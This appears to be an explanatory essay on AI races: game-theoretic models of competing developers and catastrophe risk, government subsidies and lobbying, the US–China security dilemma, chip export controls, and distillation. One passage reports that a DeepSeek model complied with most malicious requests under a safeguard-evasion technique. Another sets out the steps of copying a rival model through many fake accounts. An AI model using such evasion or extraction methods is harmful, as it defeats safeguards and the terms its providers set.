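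Gan warns against reading the 7.5% as proof that the prize causes nearly all the danger, because the contest's share depends on whether it or the hazard externality is removed first. Making the prize independent of speed, while keeping the externality, closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan removes the externality first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, since a company that counts a third of the danger gives every gain from speed three times the weight. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%.

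### Slowing down alone

Unilateral restraint means one developer slows down while its rivals remain free to continue. Gan finds that if one of three companies cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A joint promise wouldn't hold without enforcement, since each company would gain by breaking it.

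Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, if a company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Rivals in Gan's model also slow down in response to a large cut, but their response to a small cut depends on the prize. They slow down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving company keeps, and speed up if it is small. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these two cases. In practice, the harder problem is making the commitment convincing, because a company with hundreds of billions of dollars of compute to pay for will struggle to persuade anyone that it will go slowly for years.

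Companies may respond to safety requirements by racing faster, which offsets some of the benefit. In Gan's model, they do this when every company's safety share is raised from 5% to 25%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that six US companies signed in September 2026.

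Publishing everything would work much better, at least in theory. If every company released its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also advance all of them together, so each would bear the full danger of what it adds relative to what it gains. This would remove the hazard externality, and the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to.

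Companies fall far short of this ideal because they publish findings late and withhold some, and either practice restores part of the incentive to race. Releasing an open-weight model doesn't meet the ideal either, because the model's parameters don't contain all the research behind it. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, an effect Gan's model leaves out.

### How much depends on the assumptions

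Gan calls the inputs illustrative, and the assumed danger is the most contentious of them, so Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%. The racing companies would then accept a month's delay only if it reduced the hazard by at least 1.7%. That is seven times the reduction required under the common rule, down from 33 times. A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest now accounts for 44% of the difference on average, which makes the hazard externality the larger cause.

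Even 25% is well above the median estimates of 5 to 10% that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers, although a model that assumes a full-speed takeoff should have a higher figure than a general survey. Below about 12%, the calibration fails because the losses from waiting and the hazard externality would push companies past a 50% research share even without the contest.

If the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes companies settle at 50%. Gan finds that with κ at its baseline value, they race at the maximum instead.

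The most basic assumption is that time makes AI safer. If companies learned nothing from safety research, *V* would be negative, and a delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models. Neither racing companies nor coordinated ones would want to slow down. Someone who thinks companies learn about safety mainly by building more advanced models, and very little by studying existing ones, has good reason to doubt Gan's numbers.

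If a delay reduces a shared danger and an early finish wins a private prize, companies will go faster than they would if they decided together. This qualitative result is much more reliable than the numbers, and no one knows whether the difference is a few months or four years.

### Adding a second country

The competitors discussed so far all operate under one government, which could in principle impose a common rule on them, but no government can impose one on a foreign company. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues to two states racing for a dangerous military technology. Its main addition is luck. The team with the highest score always wins in the older model, whereas in this one a lead only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a quantity called decisiveness.

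Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because the more a small lead affects the outcome, the more a state gains by cutting corners to get one. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody knew whether extra effort would make a difference. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their discoveries. By 1942, the American and British governments could forecast the remaining work with some confidence, and greater funding and secrecy followed.

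Information about a rival's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous. Two states compete less when they learn that they are far apart, because the one behind has little hope of winning and the leader can be careful, but they cut back on safety when they learn that they are close. The harm outweighs the benefit only when decisiveness is high, so openness makes many races safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues match four historical cases to these possibilities:

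| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Each side hides its progress** | South Africa's secret nuclear weapons: low risk | US–Soviet missile race: high risk |
| **Each side can see the other's progress** | Space race: high risk | Countries that gave up nuclear weapons by treaty: low risk |

In the missile race, the United States rushed to catch up with a Soviet lead that didn't exist. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 of the missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the theory, and each has other possible explanations, so the cases don't test it. South Africa's neighbours, for instance, had little ability to start a nuclear race.

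The AI race between the United States and China looks most like the space race, because both sides can test each other's released models and the gap between them averages about seven months. This is worrying if a small lead in AI is decisive, but otherwise knowing the gap may calm both sides.

These models include either companies or countries, so none directly shows how domestic and foreign rivalry combine. But Armstrong and colleagues' model helps, because it shows that when every team's capability is known, the leader bases its level of safety on its lead over the second team, divided by enmity. Teams further back don't affect its choice.

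The leading American companies are closer to one another in capability than to any Chinese developer. If one of them took less care only to stay ahead of its nearest competitor, which would be another American company, domestic rivalry would have replaced foreign rivalry as the source of pressure, and Chinese companies would add none.

If the American government imposed a common rule on its own developers, their nearest unrestrained rival would be Chinese. Foreign rivalry, which had made no difference before, would then determine how long the rule could last. The American lead would at first leave developers room to be careful, but every month of delay would reduce it. Gan's common rule with a 12-month limit would use up more than the present seven-month lead if Chinese developers continued at the same speed.

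Enmity can make a rival matter even when it is further behind than another. Americans may mind losing to a Chinese company much more than losing to another American one. By the same formula, a foreign rival three times as far behind as a domestic one creates as much pressure if losing to it seems three times as bad.

Foreign rivalry can also add to domestic rivalry. In Gan's terms, a Chinese company that competes for the same customers is a fourth contestant, which raises the hazard reduction that each company demands from 8.3% to 10.6%. A government that badly wants its companies to win might also offer them contracts or subsidies, which would make the prize larger. In the model, raising the prize share from 50% to 75% pushes three companies to the maximum research share, and lowering it to 25% reduces their research share to about 8%. Once companies are already racing as fast as they can,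 another rival or a larger prize has no further effect.

The danger is even greater when safety depends on the losers' precautions as well as the winner's. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that each side then takes fewer precautions, because the benefit of its own caution depends partly on what the other side does. This situation seems likely in AI, where companies that are behind also train and release powerful models.

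### Competing to be safer

All these models treat safety as something that slows a company down and brings it no benefit. In many industries, though, safety attracts customers. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely and still have strong reasons to avoid crashes. The models largely leave out customers, reputation and legal liability, any of which might reward caution.

The most obvious omission in Gan's model is customers. In the model, a company can take compute away from its customers without losing revenue, since only the company's value at the end counts. A real company would lose revenue it needs to pay for compute. That should restrain research somewhat, although customers also tend to prefer the newest AI model, which encourages more research.

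*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) accounts for reputation in a market where one developer supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it faces penalties. Each agency can spend money on making its chatbot safer, which lowers its costs and helps it take business from the others. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's profits.

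The desire to take business from rivals makes Gan's companies reckless, but here it encourages caution, because customers can leave an agency that causes an ordinary accident for one of its rivals. After a catastrophe of the kind Gan has in mind, every company loses its business, including the careful ones, so caution brings no competitive advantage.

Tsoy's model doesn't cover catastrophes. For ordinary accidents, competition can make the products built on an AI model safer, but the developer may still invest too little in the safety of the AI model itself. Its safety work benefits all the agencies, and it captures only part of that benefit through its fees.

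Liability could in principle make a developer count the harm it does to others, but only up to the amount it can pay. A developer worth $1.5 trillion has a strong reason to avoid a $10 billion lawsuit, but liability gives it no more reason to avoid a disaster that costs $50 trillion than one that costs $2 trillion, because either would bankrupt it.

Rules can also help companies afford to be cautious. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer and a specialist company that adapts its AI for a particular use. A suitable minimum standard for both can make the product safer and leave both companies better off, because each can rely on the other to meet it. But a weak standard for the specialist alone can make the product less safe, because the developer cuts its own safety spending, knowing that the specialist must make up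 the difference. Tsoy, who models bargaining and competition in more detail, finds no such effect, so it may not be common.

Developers that ask for regulation while spending billions on faster research may be sincere. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that a company can favour industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because such rules relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

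## How companies draw their governments into the race

Companies ask their governments for much more than industry-wide rules, and AI companies usually justify their requests by saying that China must not win. Governments have their own reasons to listen. A company's foreign sales bring money home, and officials depend on companies to learn what the technology can do. Lobbyists appeal to both interests. Pressure also comes from abroad, because a rival government often treats a company's conduct as its home country's policy and responds to the whole country.

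### Profits from abroad

In 1985 the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed why a government might pay its own exporter to sell more. In their model, two companies from two countries make the same product and sell all of it in a third country. The more they sell in total, the lower the price. Suppose they sell *q1* and *q2* units, and each unit earns:

price − cost = 30 − *q1* − *q2*

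The first company makes the most profit when *q1* = (30 − *q2*) / 2, and the second when *q2* = (30 − *q1*) / 2. Each therefore sells 10 units, earns 10 on each unit and makes a profit of 100.

Now the first government pays its company 6 for every unit sold. The company chooses as if the 30 were 36, so it sells 14 units and the other company sells 8. Each unit earns 8 from the customer, and the first company gets another 6 from its taxpayers, so it makes 14 × 14 = 196. Taxpayers paid 84 of that, so the country gains 112. The other company makes 8 × 8 = 64.

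The first company couldn't have done this alone. If it just announced that it would sell 14 units, its rival wouldn't believe it, because if the rival sold 8, the first company would earn more by selling 11 than 14. The subsidy makes 14 the first company's best choice, so the rival sells only 8.

| Who pays the subsidy? | Gain to country 1 | Gain to country 2 | Profit of company 1 | Profit of company 2 |
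|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Country 1 only | 112 | 64 | 196 | 64 |
| Both countries | 72 | 72 | 144 | 144 |

Each government does better by paying the subsidy, whatever the other does. It gets 112 instead of 100 if the other holds back, and 72 instead of 64 if the other pays. So both pay and get 72, though each would get 100 if neither paid. If the governments could choose any amount, each would still settle on 6.

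The last two columns matter more for AI. Each company makes 144 in a subsidy war and 100 without one, so the companies prefer the outcome that both governments regret. This gives a company good reason to ask its government for help, and its foreign rival good reason to demand the same in reply.

Unlike in the model, governments seldom pay AI developers by the unit. They offer permits, electricity, contracts or freedom from rules. If a safety rule costs a company 6 a unit, lifting it has the same effect on sales as the subsidy and costs the treasury nothing, because the burden falls on the people exposed to the danger. In the model, customers also gain 88 from lower prices in a subsidy war, more than the 56 that the two countries lose between them. That gain is no longer reassuring if the extra output means that dangerous AI systems arrive faster.

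Avinash Dixit showed in 1984 that the best policy also depends on the number of companies. Suppose country 1 has three companies and country 2 has one. Without a subsidy, the three sell 18 units in total, but their country would gain most if they sold 15. Their government should therefore tax their exports, because they compete too hard with one another. Applied to dozens of Chinese AI developers facing a handful of American ones, the model implies that Beijing should restrain its companies and Washington should subsidise its own. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman found in 1986 that a tax can also be the better policy when companies compete on price instead of quantity. The 1985 result therefore justifies helping an AI company only if the company's market resembles the one in the model.

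Governments also have goals besides profit. If officials believe that the leading country will have a military advantage, they may keep helping AI companies long after doing so stops making financial sense. Their beliefs about that advantage come largely from the companies.

### What officials learn from companies

A developer knows what its next model can do before its government does. Government testers such as CAISI can check a model once they have it, but it is much harder to check a company's forecast of the model after that or its account of a foreign rival's plans.

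Britain's naval scare of 1909 shows how a company can help draw its government into a race. Herbert Mulliner ran the Coventry Ordnance Works, which made heavy naval guns and wanted more orders from the Admiralty. From 1906 he warned officials that the German arms-maker Krupp was enlarging its works, and that Germany would soon be able to build battleships much faster than it had announced. He got little attention until the winter of 1908–09, when other sources were reporting similar things. In March 1909 ministers heard him in person and told Parliament that Germany might have 17 modern capital ships by the spring of 1912, when it actually had nine. The opposition took up the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait". The government had planned to start four ships and add four more if necessary, and it built all eight.

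Krupp really had expanded its factories, as Mulliner said, and Germany had placed some orders early. The mistake was to assume that Germany would build as much as Krupp could, and Mulliner, who sold guns, had no reason to correct it. He wasn't the only cause of the scare, and Britain did have a serious naval rival.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022.

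Sometimes a government asks the industry to help write the assessment. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and industry insiders held many of the other seats. Its 2021 report called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

Much of this advice assumes that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI. Transformer finds little sign of that in China's own plans. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool compute, as a state project to build AGI would require. Published plans are weak evidence about secret ones, and China's military is certainly interested in AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China,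 reports that the military already buys commercial models, including some from DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. But a country can want better drones and more productive factories without running a state project to build AGI.

### One argument, many requests

Technology companies have used China as an argument against regulation since at least 2018. That year Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Meta, told the US Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. The fund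 aims to support candidates friendly to the industry and oppose policies that it says help China towards "global AI superiority".

Companies that agree about the threat ask for very different things. Anthropic's requests below come from its paper, and the other three companies' requests come from Transformer's account of their submissions, statements and advertisements.

| Company | What it wants in order to beat China | How it would benefit |
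|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls, action against copying of American models, promotion of American AI abroad | Weaker Chinese competitors and more foreign customers |
| OpenAI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, fewer copyright limits on training data | Cheaper development and a very large customer |
| Meta, through a group that it funds | No patchwork of state AI laws | Fewer rules to follow |
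| Nvidia | Looser chip controls | More chip sales |

Each company asks for policies that suit its business. Anthropic and Nvidia both say they want America to win, but they want opposite policies on chips, so that goal alone gives politicians little guidance. The companies disagree partly because they define winning differently. Anthropic cares most about who has the best model, while Nvidia argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and so measures success by adoption.

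None of this proves that the companies are insincere. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. It also discloses its own stake in the debate, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported two think tanks that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on chip controls.

Anthropic makes the fullest case. Its May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, the US government has taken no further action. Chinese models are only a few months behind, Chinese-built data centres have spread through poorer countries, and the Chinese government uses AI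 for hacking and for repression that no longer needs many human enforcers.

In the paper, Anthropic also argues for a long lead on safety grounds. If the two countries are close, it says, companies will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese developers currently take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

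The formal models of racing support only part of this. Anthropic's nearest rivals are American, so pushing Chinese developers further back wouldn't by itself make Anthropic or OpenAI more careful. A longer lead would help if Washington imposed a common rule on all American developers, because a 12-month delay like the one Gan modelled would fit within a lead of 12 to 24 months. So the safety case for chip controls works only if America uses part of its lead to be more careful, but in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the lead is still growing.

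A company that uses the AI race to argue for a policy can't control what others conclude from it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for both a slowdown in AI and continued curbs on China. American politicians were keener on the curbs. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown the next day, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Two days later the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

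### Would safety rules lose the race?

Johnson used the argument in its most common form, which is that rules slow American companies and therefore help China. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025 after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race, but the ban never became law.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that it depends on three assumptions:

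- A burst of speed gives a country a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow companies down a great deal.
- A country with a faster but less regulated industry is safer overall.

Abiri disputes that the lead will last, pointing out that the gap between American and Chinese scores shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is the weakest of the replies, because the lead measured in time is still about seven months. But a lead that short is little to gain from giving up permanent safeguards.

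Abiri's evidence on how rules affect competitiveness comes mostly from other industries, where researchers have generally found that environmental regulation does little harm and can prompt companies to innovate. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because no carmaker has competed with a rival whose products help design their own successors.

The third reply seems the most persuasive. A rule against releasing a model that can help design a biological weapon protects the country that adopts it. Without the rule, the country's industry would move slightly faster, but the model could reach the country's enemies as well as its own citizens.

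*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates how much safety laws add to the cost of training a frontier model. Laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the biggest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. If the testing costs $25 million and training costs at least $25 billion, the tests add at most 0.1%. People at AI laboratories thought that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%, and the next round of likely demands might add another 1%. With that 2% increase, a country that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

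The post treats a tenfold compute advantage as a lead of one to two years. If equal multiples of compute buy equal amounts of time, a 2% cost shortens that lead by three to six days. The same calculation with today's lead of about seven months on seven times the compute gives two days. By contrast, the post estimates that selling advanced American chips directly to China could cut the compute advantage to about twofold, which would reduce a lead of one to two years to between four and seven months. It notes that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules have also supported these sales.

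Rules might even help, because better security at data centres keeps out Chinese spies and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. A catastrophe could also cause a panic that harms the industry far more than a 1% cost would.

The companies reasonably answer that they worry about what comes after these laws, since fifty states might each pass something different. Astral Codex Ten agrees that some rules are much more expensive, citing Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI, which would burden every school and small business that uses the technology to make decisions. Delay also matters more than money, because a company that must wait a month for approval loses that month however much compute it owns. If AI is about to speed up AI research, a small lead could grow into a large one, so a country might regret losing even a few weeks.

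The United States could lose its lead if it slowed down for a long time and China didn't, so the race argument is a strong objection to such a slowdown. But companies and their allies have used it mainly to fight laws requiring testing and disclosure, against which it is weak.

### How China reads American companies

In September 2026 the Chinese government had to respond to US agencies and an American company within a few days. On 8 September three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It called distillation a normal technique that American companies also use. The ministry accused Washington of tying certain companies' interests to national security, and it suspected that the agencies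 wanted to give official backing to unfair terms in those companies' user agreements, such as broad geographic restrictions. It also said that China would retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on these grounds.

Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September. No American official had written any of it, but this time China's Foreign Ministry responded. A spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

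Many Chinese commentators explain Anthropic's conduct by its commercial interests. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) cites an analysis that put the price of Anthropic's models at two to three times that of OpenAI's and dozens of times that of DeepSeek's. A company that charges that much has a lot to gain if customers can't buy Chinese models. In People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, says that an AI company seems more important, and becomes more valuable, when people believe its technology will decide national security.

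So these critics think the company and the government use each other, and they reach much the same conclusion as if they had confused the two. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who think that Amodei's call for a slowdown and Johnson's refusal of one both serve to contain China. One of them, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, says that no company will actually slow down and that each wants the others to, which would make a call for caution another way to compete.

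State media publish what the authorities want readers to hear, so these articles are poor evidence of what Chinese officials privately believe. Military journals are probably better evidence, because officers and researchers write in them for one another. *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao's 2025 doctoral thesis, examines more than 11,000 Chinese military publications from around the time that AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Xiao used synthetic control, a method that estimates what would have happened without an event by combining comparison cases the event didn't affect. After AlphaGo's win, the number of publications on military AI rose well above that estimate.

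Xiao also examined the reasoning in the publications and found that the Chinese military treated DeepMind's abilities as a sign of American AI power. DeepMind was a London laboratory with an American owner, and its program played a board game. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, some Chinese military strategists came to expect that machines would one day fight too fast for people to follow, and that keeping humans in control of every decision could become a liability.

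The thesis measures writing rather than weapons or budgets, and it covers one event from ten years ago. AlphaGo was also unusually famous in China, where Go is an ancient national game. Still, the thesis is the best available evidence that a foreign military reacted to a company's product as if a state had made it.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state feel threatened. The second state arms in response, the first takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and both end up less safe, even if neither wanted to attack.

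Private companies make the dilemma harder to escape. A government can reassure a rival by cancelling a weapon or limiting its numbers, but the American government can't cancel a model it doesn't own or stop a chief executive from publishing an essay about keeping China behind. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that foreign governments might wrongly believe that an American developer has close links with its government. They cite Xiao's findings on AlphaGo as an example.

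Patell and Guest are concerned with an extreme case, in which a country fears that American AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten its survival. They doubt that AI will necessarily give anyone so much power, but a rival only has to believe it. The rival can then attack first or hope that the United States won't abuse its position. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained America later turns aggressive, *c* the cost of a preventive war to the rival, and *V* the harm that an aggressive America would do to it. The rival holds back only if:

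*p* ≤ *c* / *V*

If war would do the rival 10 units of harm and American domination would do it 100, the rival will tolerate at most a 10% chance of aggression. If domination would do it 1,000 units of harm, it will tolerate at most 1%. Companies raise the rival's estimate of *V* when they tell investors and politicians that their technology will decide the balance of power. They may also raise its estimate of *p* when they call for their country to use its lead against the rival.

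War isn't the most likely result. Patell and Guest also mention that a country that fears falling behind might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep up. Individual engineers can reason in the same way. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to take over the specialised programming that Liu loves. Liu keeps working on it anyway, because other companies would build the same systems even if DeepSeek's staff slowed down. Liu also thinks that everyone should have cheap access to the best AI and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. This distrust is directed at the companies themselves and has little to do with the American government.

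The past decade fits the pattern of a security dilemma, because at nearly every step people on one side could point to something the other side had just done. A Google laboratory released AlphaGo in 2016, and Chinese military writers took notice. In 2017 Beijing published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, this plan started American fears of losing an AI race. American companies began to cite those fears in Congress, Schmidt's commission based recommendations on them, and in October 2022 Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic's 2026 paper cites China's military use of AI and Beijing's spending on chips as reasons to tighten the restrictions. Each of these steps also had other causes, and Beijing would surely have taken an interest in AI without AlphaGo.

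Anthropic thinks a larger American lead would make productive safety talks with China more likely, because the United States would have more influence. But Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that if Washington wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to compute, Beijing will ask what that cooperation is supposed to look like. Race rhetoric can also hinder safety advocates inside China. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, while Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a 2025 AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening sentence made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

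## How technology passes between rival countries through companies

A longer American lead would matter little if rivals acquired the technology as fast as American companies developed it. Secret state programmes leak too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and in 1949 it tested a close copy, four years after the first American test. But the Soviet Union needed spies because the project sold nothing, published almost nothing during the war and had officers who read its scientists' mail. An AI company makes money by letting strangers use its models. It buys chips from a supplier that also wants foreign customers, and its researchers can leave for a rival. Chinese developers can therefore learn a lot from American ones through ordinary business, which is probably one reason they trail by months rather than years.

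### Chips

Nvidia gains from every sale of chips to China. American developers lose from the same sales, because the chips strengthen their competitors. Since 2025 the US government has sided with each in turn:

- In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier limits. Three months later it let them resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
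- In May 2025 it announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration.
- In January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200, a much stronger chip, and began to judge them case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters had to certify that there was enough supply in the United States and guard against remote use by others.
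- In November 2026 it tightened the rules again and extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, negotiated the H200 arrangement with President Trump. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, which gave it a financial interest in the sales too.

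In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China despite US approval (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips instead. In August it began to approve some H200 imports, but each company, reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

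Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That is about 1% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on capital projects over roughly the same months. Nvidia stopped these sales in November, although the US still allowed them.

Beijing's import limits weaken Huang's argument that giving up the Chinese market would hurt America, because China was building its own chip industry whether or not Nvidia sold there. As long as the limits remain, they also make legal chip sales less of a danger to the American lead than critics feared.

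Smuggling is probably the larger leak, judging by Epoch AI's estimates. On 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia had built software to help detect smuggling but that no company could stop it alone. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

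Chinese companies can also use the chips without importing them. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, built data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology giants (TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). American officials reportedly suspect a former Megaspeed executive of ties to Chinese intelligence.

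The rule of November 2026 is aimed at companies like Megaspeed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts:

- Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if the centre provides "significant" compute to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold works out at about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier developer uses.
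- Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, with an exception for companies that have their headquarters in the United States.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The US government can close this channel only with help from the companies that sell the chips and run the data centres, because they know who the customers are. Nvidia and the data-centre operators lose business, while American cloud companies gain an advantage over local ones in the five countries. Government agencies also have to agree with each other. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, although the bureau normally writes such rules.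 Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this to mean that the bureau's parent department, Commerce, had resisted "to the bitter end".

### Distillation

Chips give a developer the means to train a model, and distillation gives it something to train on. Copying a rival's model usually takes four steps:

1. The developer writes many prompts that call for a skill it wants, such as repairing faulty software.
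2. It sends them to the stronger model through a large number of accounts and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
3. It discards the bad answers.
4. It trains its own model to give a higher probability to each successive word of the good ones.

The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts, then train the weaker model to earn higher grades. DeepSeek used Claude this way, according to Anthropic's account in TechInformed.

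In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that developers use to make smaller versions of their own models, but complains that Chinese competitors used fake accounts and broke its terms of service. Anthropic repeated the charge in a June letter to two senators, which Tom's Hardware describes, and in a September report that Begeek summarises in *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in a joint advisory the same month.

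| Accuser and date | Chinese developers | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | 16 million exchanges, 24,000 accounts |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges, 25,000 accounts |
| US agencies, September 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Billions of words and word fragments |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba, Moonshot and others | Nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of them by Alibaba |

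The June accusation covers 45 days, which makes it possible to work out how busy the accounts were:

28,800,000 exchanges ÷ 25,000 accounts ÷ 45 days ≈ 26 a day

A programmer could easily send 26 requests in a day, so a single account might not have looked suspicious. Anthropic had to find patterns across many accounts. It says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. It also reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours (Babu, in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*).

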